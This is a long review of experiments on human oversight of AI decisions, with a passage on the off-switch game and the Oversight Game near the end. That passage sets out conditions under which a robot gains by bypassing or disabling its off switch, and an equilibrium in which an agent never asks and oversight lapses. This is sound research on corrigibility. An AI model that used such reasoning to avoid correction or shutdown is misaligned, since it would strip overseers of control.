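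*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* as evidence that teams of people and AI often fail to beat the better of the two working alone. A company can't predict its own results from an average over so many tasks, so the individual experiments are also worth examining.

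### Better than people alone, worse than the machine

Several experiments measured how well people did alone, how well they did with advice, and how well the machine did alone. Green and Chen ran theirs on Mechanical Turk in March 2019 for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They had 1,156 people estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial, and 732 people estimate the risk that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 cases, and the score was 1 minus the squared error, as in Noti and Chen's experiment.

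In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 people whether each of 50 defendants in Florida would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered alone, saw a program's prediction, and answered again. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with answers from a simulated face-recognition system.

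| Task | People alone | People with advice | Machine alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before trial (score) | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 46% |
| Loan default (score) | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 68% |
| Reoffending (% right) | 60.2 | 61.6 | 68 | 18% |
| Face matching (% right) | 82.2 | 91.3 | 95 | 71% |

Anyone who always followed the machine's advice would have got the result in the "machine alone" column, so the shortfall comes entirely from cases where people departed from that advice.

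In the reoffending task, people mostly ignored the program's answers. When their first answer differed from the program's, they kept their own about 77% of the time. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers, and the small rise in accuracy implies that about 230 changes were for the better and 160 for the worse. They knew the program was right only 68% of the time. That was better than their own record, but it may have seemed too low to be worth following.

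In the face-matching results, people on average corrected about 56% of the system's errors (the catch rate) and changed about 7% of its correct answers to wrong ones (the false-override rate). The catch rate was roughly 8 times the false-override rate. With a system that is 95% accurate, it would have to be 19 times as high for people to correct as many errors as they introduce.

Automation bias accounts for only part of the errors that people missed, because some were hard to spot even without advice. Carragher and colleagues could separate the two causes because other participants had judged the same pairs without advice. Those participants got about 78% right, while people who had seen the system's wrong answer got 56% right. The difference of 22 percentage points directly measures how much wrong advice misled people.

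Before the assisted round, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the system. On the pairs the system got wrong, the 130 who trusted it were right 53% of the time, while the 30 who didn't were right 67% of the time. Yet those who trusted it improved more overall, by a median of 10 percentage points against 6.25, because its advice was usually right. A manager might therefore encourage trust to raise overall accuracy but discourage it to help overseers catch errors. The size of the difference in catching errors is uncertain, because each participant saw only two system errors and few participants distrusted the system.

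Results also varied considerably between people. Thirty-seven of the 160 people beat the system, and 15 of them got every pair right. If everyone had the same catch and false-override rates, only about 11% would have beaten the system by chance, but 23% did, so some people probably are better overseers than others. People who matched or beat the system tended to be better at matching faces unaided, averaging 85.7% compared with 79.2% for the rest.

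These results may not justify a border agency selecting staff for this ability, because the researchers deliberately gave the simulated system extra errors. The best real systems exceed 99.9% accuracy on standard tests with good photographs. Those tests are easier than this one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a better system would leave even talented overseers little to correct. The participants were also members of the public, and everyone did the unassisted round first, so practice may account for some of their improvement.

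### Why people like to adjust, and what it does to accuracy

If people dislike handing decisions to a machine, the right to change its output might persuade them to use it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this with 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test from nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They could get a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles, and the researchers had selected recommendations from the two sources that differed by at most 2 percentiles.

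One group of 108 people had to accept the recommendation of whichever source they chose, and they chose the model 66% of the time. The other 184 could change the recommendation before submitting it, and they chose the model about 73% of the time.

Earlier work had found that people were reluctant to use algorithms, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Sele and Chugunova cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and others in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Participants in the Zurich experiment never learned the true ranks, so they never saw the model fail. That may explain why most of them preferred it even when they couldn't change anything.

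Letting participants adjust the recommendations made predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 17.4 percentiles in the group that had to accept the recommendations and 18.0 in the group that could change them (p = 0.04). Participants who could make changes did so often, adjusting 63% of the recommendations. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, including recommendations they left unchanged.

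Large adjustments can do little to improve accuracy when participants see only the facts the model used. Suppose the model predicts that a student is at the 50th percentile, but she actually scored at the 85th. If the nine facts had hinted at her higher score, the model would probably have predicted a higher rank. A participant who sees the same nine facts has no particular reason to move the prediction up instead of down. If no adjustment overshot the true rank, the reported averages imply that about 54% of the total movement was away from the truth, close to what random adjustments would produce.

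Participants were especially poor at fixing the largest errors. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by 26 percentiles or more, and 64% of the others. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. A company would want the reverse from an overseer, but the pattern makes sense if the worst errors come from facts that nobody in the experiment could see.

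The experiment also measured a mild form of automation bias. Participants were equally likely to change a recommendation from the model or from a person, but when they did, they moved the person's about 0.9 percentiles further, even though the two recommendations were nearly identical. Final predictions based on the model's recommendations were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

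The loss of 0.6 percentiles might be worth accepting if staff would otherwise ignore the model. The experiment can't show whether it is, because nobody made predictions without a recommendation, and people who turned down the model got an equally good recommendation from a person. If an office had the same figures but staff who turned down the model had to work alone, letting staff adjust the model's predictions would lower the average error only if their unaided error was above about 24 percentiles. Below that, the adjustments would add more error than the wider use of the model would remove.

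People also want oversight for reasons other than accuracy. The same participants were asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Their average answer was 75, and over 30% answered 100.

### When people improved on the machine

An overseer is most likely to help when the machine makes an error that a person can recognise. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that child-welfare screeners overrode faulty risk scores. The screeners were doing their real jobs, unlike most participants in the experiments above.

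Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a similar situation in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one of their studies, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that read pictures of the cards. The model first showed its readings, such as the player's total and the dealer's card, and then recommended a move. Some participants could correct these readings with sliders, after which the model recalculated its advice. One version of the model was accurate, and the other often misread cards because the researchers had trained it on a different design of aces and sevens.

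The researchers judged each move against a standard strategy guide. The table shows the share of right moves for players who could correct the readings. Some of these players also saw heat maps of the areas the model relied on.

| Model | Players who made corrections | Players who made none |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Accurate, with heat maps | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Inaccurate | 84.3% | 75.7% |
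| Inaccurate, with heat maps | 86.6% | 83.5% |

Corrections were associated with better play only when the model was inaccurate, as one would expect if people were fixing real mistakes. But only 23 of the 52 players who could make corrections chose to do so, and they may have been more attentive or better at blackjack to begin with. The overall difference between players who made corrections and those who made none was not statistically significant.

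It is also unclear whether these players beat the model, because Furby and colleagues report the inaccurate model's success rate at choosing moves as 81.3% in one place and 96.4% in another. The higher figure matches the model's success rate at reading cards, so it is probably an error. The players who made corrections did slightly better than the model alone if 81.3% is right, but much worse if 96.4% is right.

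The same researchers tested 12 dermatology specialists and trainees on ten photographs of skin conditions. Using the model, they were right 78.3% of the time, while the model alone was right on 70% of the photographs. No specialist worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it made them more or less accurate.

The best evidence that a person and a machine together can do better than either alone comes from the 2026 inventory experiment. Sixty-nine participants played a classroom game, deciding how much stock to order each period. A standard formula from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, suggested an order. In some versions, a language model that had seen the formula's suggestion also proposed an order and explained its reasoning. Each participant was supposed to play three games, each with a different way of dividing the work, but some didn't finish.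 Baek and colleagues converted profits to a common score.

| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| The language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who made every order themselves with the language model's help did better than either people or the model working alone, by statistically significant margins. But when the model made the orders and the person only gave written guidance, the result was no better than that of the model alone. A person who notices a problem just after a pause for guidance must wait several periods to raise it, then rely on the model to turn a general remark into the right order quantity. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that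 a better model or more frequent guidance might narrow the gap.

In one game, people added value when shipments never arrived. Suppose the target is 100 units, the shop has 20, and another 60 are supposedly on their way. The formula orders 20. If the shipment of 60 has disappeared, the shop needs 80, but the formula still counts the missing units as on their way. The language model sometimes failed to detect the loss, and participants then ordered more than it recommended. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and, when the product was a blazer, to the change of season.

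An average gain doesn't prove that any individual did better with the machine than both would have done separately. Suppose half of all people score 0.4 alone, the other half score 0.6, and the machine scores 0.5. If the weaker people copy the machine and the stronger people ignore it, the average is 0.55. That is higher than the score of the machine or the average person, although nobody has beaten both the machine's score and their own solo score. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many participants did better with the language model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone.

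No participant played the same game both alone and with the machine, so the share who gained from working with it had to be estimated by comparing groups. For example, if the better of a person's own score and the machine's is 0.5 or less for 70% of people, but only 30% score 0.5 or less as a team, then at least 40% must have scored higher as a team than either they or the machine did alone. This holds regardless of which individuals had which scores. The largest such gap in each of the three games suggested that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of participants had gained.

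The two lower figures warrant some caution because each group had only about 21 people. Two random groups of that size can easily show a largest gap of nearly 20 percentage points even if the advice makes no difference. The evidence for individual gains is convincing in one game and only suggestive in the other two.

The experiment also had no participants who worked without advice. Its "human alone" group saw the formula's recommendation, so the comparison shows only what a language model adds to an existing system. The participants were volunteers in a classroom, with no money or grades at stake.

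A small study of working professionals had a similar result. In *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis*, Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 property experts to value new apartments in Vienna. Their model, trained on 21,736 earlier sales, was about as accurate as the experts, but experts who saw its estimates were more accurate than the model or the experts alone. However, the researchers told the experts that the estimates came from a human expert, to avoid both blind trust and suspicion. The study therefore shows that the model's estimates were useful, but not how experts would have treated them if they had known the source.

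### Why the results differ

How much the machine outperforms the person explains part of the pattern. In the face-matching task, the system was right 95% of the time and people 82%. If their errors were unrelated, the system would be right in about 81% of their disagreements, so an overseer would need a good reason to overrule it. If both were right 82% of the time, each would be right in half of their disagreements, and even a slight ability to tell which was right would improve the result. In the property study, the experts and the model were about equally accurate. In the inventory game, people advised by the formula scored almost as well as the language model. Both studies found that combining people and the model improved results.

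People need more than equal ability to improve a recommendation, though. The recommendations in the Zurich experiment were no better than those of ordinary people, yet adjustments still made them worse. The participants had no information beyond what went into the recommendations. By contrast, people in the inventory game could work out from the screen that a shipment had gone missing, and the property experts could consult sources the model hadn't used.

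Data from real companies fit this explanation. Baek and colleagues cite an analysis by Fildes and colleagues of sales forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where small adjustments to the computer's forecast tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. A planner who knows about a big promotion has reason to change the forecast substantially, while one who changes it by 2% may only be tinkering. A company could check its own records for this pattern and perhaps require a written reason for any change.

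Even people with useful information may combine it badly with the machine's advice. Kmen and colleagues describe an experiment with 227 radiologists, who read X-rays with or without the patient's history and with or without an AI prediction. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its predictions did not always improve their diagnoses, because they made mistakes when revising their opinions.

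People also have trouble judging when to rely on a machine. More confident participants were not more accurate in any of Green and Chen's experimental arms, and explaining the model's predictions didn't significantly improve participants' scores. The reoffending experiment was slightly more encouraging. Its participants were more likely to depart from the program's advice in cases that a commercial risk tool also placed near the middle of its scale, so they had some sense of which cases were difficult.

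Paying people for correct answers did not make them more accurate, probably because they were already trying to be right. In a follow-up, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid 20 people £0.20 for each right answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. The paid participants were 59.6% accurate after seeing the advice, compared with 61.6% for the unpaid participants, and were no more likely to change their answers.

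Paying people to agree with the machine did change their answers. Under one scheme, participants earned £0.10 whenever they agreed with it, right or wrong. If they disagreed, they earned £0.20 for being right and lost £0.50 for being wrong, so disagreeing was worthwhile only if they were at least 86% sure. Accuracy rose to 64.5%, still below the machine's 68%. Another scheme paid £0.50 for correct disagreement and charged £0.20 for incorrect disagreement, which made disagreeing worthwhile at 43% certainty. It also led people to change more answers, but accuracy stayed at 61.3%.

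Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the differences in accuracy may not be reliable. A company that penalises overseers heavily for wrong overrides may get more accurate decisions, but only because its overseers have stopped overseeing. They will also be less willing to speak up when the machine breaks down.

In these experiments, giving people feedback on results either had no effect or made their performance worse. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants did not rely on the program more when they were told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned each outcome scored 0.751 on the pretrial task, compared with 0.774 for those who saw only the model's prediction. On the loan task, the scores were 0.779 and 0.802, respectively.

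The harm came from how people read the feedback. A defendant either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, so participants saw outcomes that amounted to 0% or 100%, and many began to predict those extremes. If 30% of defendants of a certain kind break the terms, predicting 30% for each earns an average score of 0.79, while predicting 0% earns 0.70, even though 0% looks perfect in seven cases out of ten. Participants in the reoffending study could only answer yes or no, so they couldn't make this mistake.

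Feedback may still be useful. Participants got it one case at a time, for at most 50 cases, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 30% estimate was sensible. A monthly summary such as "the machine was right on 70% of the claims you overrode" would be much easier to learn from, though neither experiment tested one.

The timing of the advice may also matter. In the best of Green and Chen's arrangements, people made their own prediction first, then saw the model's and could revise theirs. They scored 0.782 on the pretrial task and 0.813 on loans, slightly above those who saw the model's prediction straight away. Even their first predictions were better than those of people who never saw the model, apparently because they had learned something about the task from its earlier predictions. But participants in the reoffending study also answered first, and most of them simply kept their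 answers, so deciding first does not guarantee that people will use advice well.

### Effects on fairness

An overseer could correct a machine's biased decisions, but could also introduce bias into a fair machine's decisions by overruling it more readily for some people than for others. Green and Chen tested whether overseers introduce bias this way in their pretrial experiment. Their model did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race, as a judge would.

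The model's influence is how far its prediction pulled people away from what others had predicted without it. A value of 0 means that a person ignored the model, and 1 means that the person adopted its prediction completely. When people simply saw the model's prediction, and it was higher than the unaided one, the average influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

Suppose that unaided people put the risk of two defendants, one Black and one white, at 30%, and the model puts it at 50%. If the model's influence is 0.50 for the Black defendant and 0.12 for the white one, the final estimates are 40% and about 32%. A court that detained everyone above 35% would detain the Black defendant and release the white one, although the model had given both the same risk.

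In every arm where people saw the model's prediction, they set the risk higher than the model did for Black defendants, on average, and lower for white defendants. The gap between these adjustments was 2.3 percentage points when people simply saw the prediction and 4.1 when they also learned the outcomes. When people made their own prediction first, the gap was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. That arrangement also gave the most accurate predictions, while feedback made both accuracy and fairness worse.

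These measures show that people responded to the same model differently depending on the defendant's race, but not whether the model widened the racial gap in the final predictions or whether people made more errors about one group than the other. Green and Chen could not repeat the test with the loan data because it contained no information on race. The experiment also can't show whether people would correct a discriminatory model, because the one used for defendants was well calibrated, meaning that its stated risks matched how often defendants broke the terms of release. The Biermann experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, since people who saw a biased algorithm explained decided no better on average.

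The participants were not judges, but research on real courts has raised similar concerns. Green and Chen cite an analysis of Broward County, Florida, in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category. Another analysis found that judges' use of a risk assessment in Kentucky increased pretrial racial disparities. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia also often overrode recommendations to release people, so the tools did not produce the lasting increase in releases that their supporters wanted.

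An overseer's priorities also affect who is harmed by mistakes. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues charged participants more for wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend, the share of non-reoffenders whom participants misjudged fell from 34.8% to 30.2%, but the share of reoffenders whom they missed rose from 42.3% to 48.3%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When missing a reoffender carried the larger penalty instead, the share missed fell to 33.5%, but participants misjudged 49% of non-reoffenders. If a court lets each overseer decide which error is worse, similar defendants may get different decisions depending on who oversees their cases.

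## When should the machine act, and when should it ask?

A person's review improves some decisions and makes others worse, so a machine should ideally ask only where the answer is likely to help. Suppose the expense machine can settle a claim itself or send its proposed decision to the clerk. The machine is right with probability p. Let L be the loss when a wrong decision goes through, M the loss when the clerk changes a right decision to a wrong one, and c the loss of the clerk's time for each question.

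If the machine acts, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c, still loses (1 − p)(1 − h)L through errors that the clerk misses, and loses another pfM through right decisions that the clerk spoils. Here h is the catch rate and f the false-override rate, as before. Asking is cheaper when

(1 − p)hL > c + pfM

The left side is the loss that the clerk prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes. Solving for p gives the confidence below which the machine should ask:

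p < (hL − c) / (hL + fM)

With L = €100, M = €10, c = €2, f = 5% and h = 60%, the machine should ask when it is less than about 96% confident.

| Change to the example | Ask below |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Clerk catches only 20% of errors | 88% |
| A question costs €20 | 66% |
| A wrong decision costs €1,000 | 99.6% |

The machine should ask a less observant clerk less often. If the clerk catches fewer than 2% of errors, the machine should never ask, however unsure it is, because asking would lose more than the clerk could save.

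If the clerk never makes mistakes, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L, or 98% here. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use this version for language-model agents. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a similar rule for an agent that can hand its task to a more reliable "senior". If the senior is right 95% of the time and handing over costs €2, the agent should hand over when its confidence is below 93%. If finishing the task alone would cost another €5 in computing, the threshold rises to 98%.

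All these rules treat the overseer's accuracy as fixed, although a person who gets too many questions may stop reading them.

### Why confidence must match accuracy

The rule works only if the machine's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the machine is right. Suppose the machine reports 97% confidence on a group of claims but gets only 85% of them right. It acts, at an average cost of €15 a claim, when asking would have cost about €8.40. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the machine reports 90% confidence on claims it gets right 99% of the time, it asks, at a cost of about €2.90 a claim, when acting would have cost €1.

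Besides being calibrated, the machine must be able to tell easy claims from hard ones. A machine that reports 90% for every claim and gets 900 out of 1,000 right is perfectly calibrated, but it would ask about all of them, for a total loss of €6,450. If it can separate the 200 claims it gets right 60% of the time from the 800 it gets right 97.5% of the time, it will ask only about the 200, which reduces the total loss to €5,660 and the clerk's reading to a fifth.

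DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions with known answers, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass the case to a person half the time.

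This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so the fitted line implied that they would usually ask even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. These prompts didn't state any penalties, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that switched models could unexpectedly get very different behaviour.

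The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 (66%) combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its confidence was as much as 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some online comments. The method assumes that models ask only because they are unsure, so a model that tends to ask for other reasons could look less confident than it is.

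Telling a model the penalties for wrong answers and for questions doesn't guarantee that it will use them. If a wrong answer is penalized four times as heavily as a question, the model should act only when its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, chose correctly between acting and asking 62% of the time without being told the penalties and 64% of the time when told them. When it was also allowed to reason before answering, it chose correctly 79% of the time.

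Training worked much better. After the researchers trained the same model on worked examples of the cost calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision that wasn't in its training data. But when they removed the accuracy hint, its score fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy figure. The model had learned the arithmetic but still couldn't judge its own accuracy, and nobody in an expense office would supply the hint.

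### Learning to defer

An asking threshold leaves the machine's decisions unchanged, whereas in learning to defer, developers train one system both to decide and to choose which cases go to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) divides this system into a classifier, which picks an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the classifier or the person decides. Training aims to minimise the sum of the machine's errors on cases it keeps and the person's errors on cases it passes on.

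When asking carries no penalty, all errors are equally bad, and the person decides from scratch, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. If that answer has an 80% chance of being right, the machine should keep a claim that the clerk would get right 70% of the time and pass on one that the clerk would get right 95% of the time. An older approach, dating back to work by Chow in 1970, gives every deferral the same fixed penalty, so it can't account for what a particular person is good at.

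Learning to defer assumes that the person probably knows things the machine doesn't, as *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) makes explicit.

Mozannar and Sontag show that when a machine is too simple to learn everything, it can be a mistake to train it normally, estimate the clerk's accuracy separately and compare the two. Suppose 600 claims are foreign and 400 domestic, and the clerk is always right about the foreign ones. A simple machine trained on all 1,000 might learn a compromise that gets 80% of each kind right. If it then defers the foreign claims to the clerk, the team gets 600 + 320 = 920 right. But if developers train the machine's predictions and its rule for deferring together, it can specialise in domestic claims. If it gets 98% of those right, the team gets 600 + 392 = 992 right.

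To train both parts together, Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask" as one more possible answer. The expense machine would have five options: its four responses and "ask". It gives each a probability, and training minimises

loss = −log P(right response) − [person was right] × log P(ask)

where the bracket is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise. The machine thus always learns to favour the right response, but learns to favour asking only from cases where asking would have worked.

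Suppose that, for some kind of claim, paying in full is right 60% of the time and the clerk is right 80% of the time. When the loss is at its minimum, the machine gives "pay in full" a probability of 0.6/1.8 (33%) and "ask" a probability of 0.8/1.8 (44%). "Ask" has the highest probability, so the machine defers to the clerk, who is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best policy if the model is flexible enough to represent it.

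The method needs past cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer, and offices rarely have many. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) therefore studies how to choose the most useful cases for people to label. The old data would also become misleading if a new clerk took over or the current one improved with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem, starting from the same loss.

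Noti and Chen studied the reverse problem, in which a person decides and the machine learns when to offer advice. They used 6,250 earlier predictions about defendants to train an advising policy to show the algorithm's prediction only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's first guess. The policy chose correctly 74% of the time, while always giving advice would have been right 42% of the time. People with the selective adviser scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the advice.

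People also adopted the advice more often when it was selective, 74% of the time compared with 31% when it wasn't. Good timing doesn't explain most of this difference, because people who got advice at random times adopted it 68% of the time. But the random group scored only 0.755, so timing still matters even when people follow advice more readily.

### The off-switch game

These methods assume that once designers have worked out when a machine should ask, it will ask. But a machine that pursues its own estimate of what is best might avoid any question that could lead a person to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

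In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure how good a possible action would be. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot instead waits for a perfect judge, who allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting therefore gains the robot 6 on average, even though the action is probably good.

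Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfect judge's decision than by acting or switching itself off, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot can learn from the decision whether the action is good.

Real judges make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting when the person sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the judge errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

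7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the judge errs more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch and act. This is the same condition as the asking rule with L = 20, M = 10 and no penalty for asking.

The 46% limit on the judge's error rate depends on how unsure the robot is. If the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.99, it estimates that acting now is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the judge's error rate. It will therefore wait only if the judge errs less than 2% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, it has no reason to wait for a judge who might make a mistake.

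Sometimes a machine is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would use the same reasoning to override a competent adult. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because then it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

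### Objections to the off-switch result

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an objection by Carey, who argued that a robot with wrong beliefs about a person's rationality or values can still resist correction. In the example, waiting is worth 6.35 when the judge errs 5% of the time. A robot that wrongly believes the judge is no better than a coin toss would value waiting at 0.5 and act at once. Safety therefore depends on the designers getting this estimate right before they need the switch.

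Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that a robot taking orders from an imperfect person can do better by working out what the person wants than by following every order literally. This advantage shrinks if the robot misunderstands which things the person cares about or how rational they are. The researchers suggest that robots should use judgement about orders but lean towards obedience.

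Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could also disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide. In the example, waiting for a judge who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.7. Disabling the switch first would be worth 7 if the robot could then find out, with certainty and without losing any value, whether the action was good.

Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth waiting for if the robot knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

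| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell which type of code it has, so the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The pair then averages 1 over all four combinations. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, their average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best joint plan, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user never makes a reasoning mistake.

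If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that telling the person more, or letting the assistant know less, can make the assistant wait less often. They also assume that getting the person's answer has no downside in itself, and cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original result needs this assumption.

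These mathematical results apply to a robot that actually aims at a person's good. Whether training can produce such a robot is a separate problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also criticises an earlier version of the game because its robot doesn't learn the person's preferences.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision, but an agent usually makes many, and a person can't watch them all. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this as a repeated game. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that chooses at every step whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask". At the same moment, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

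| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can intervene only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the agent's reasons for asking. As a result, the off switch has no effect when the agent chooses to act without asking.

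Overman and Bayati's first theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting more independently can't hurt the person. It assumes a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes policy. It also assumes that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked (the ask-burden assumption). If the agent then gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the shared function rises and nothing else in the person's payoff falls, so the person can't be worse off.

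The ask-burden assumption would fail if, for example, the clerk learned the job by answering the machine's questions. The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. But it is hard to write a reward that includes everything the person cares about.

The other main theorem uses a shared reward that subtracts points for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If at least one pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, the pair that does so with the least oversight is stable. Neither side can lower the penalty for oversight by changing only its own policy without risking an unsafe action.

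This shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that the players will find it. Overman and Bayati point out that in potential games, simple learning methods converge to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. But under their rules, it is also an equilibrium for the agent to always play and the person to always trust. If the person always trusts, the agent loses points by asking and changes nothing, and if the agent always plays, overseeing is just as pointless. Two learners could settle into this equilibrium and continue to do damage.

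In their experiments, the learners avoided this trap. One experiment used a grid in which an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers then put lava in three places along it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it replaced the agent's action with a random safe one. The safety violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 rounds of training, while the share of steps that involved asking or overseeing dropped from about 50% to 28%.

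The other experiment used 144 tasks with software tools. One task was to give guests access to a smart lock, but the instructions didn't make clear who the guests were or how long they should have access. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the person. The table shows how they behaved on tasks they hadn't trained on, averaged over ten training runs.

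| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The experiment tested whether the two models could learn to coordinate without communicating, and they did. But no human took part, and the simulation made every risky step safe if the agent asked and the overseer responded, so the overseer in effect caught 100% of the errors. A real overseer who missed 40% of them would let some damage through, and asking would be less useful. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people are still needed.

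### Do agents adjust to the person they work with?

Under the asking rule, a machine should involve a capable partner more often than a weak one. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with four language models and four people. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and the team won when either reached the target. The model chose whether to move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or hand over the move without a suggestion.

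The researchers varied who started closer to the target. The nearer figure was always five steps away, and the other started either seven steps away or in the same place. The model saw the whole maze but had to work out the distances itself. Each model played 40 games in each condition. The last three columns show how often its first move involved the person.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
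|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

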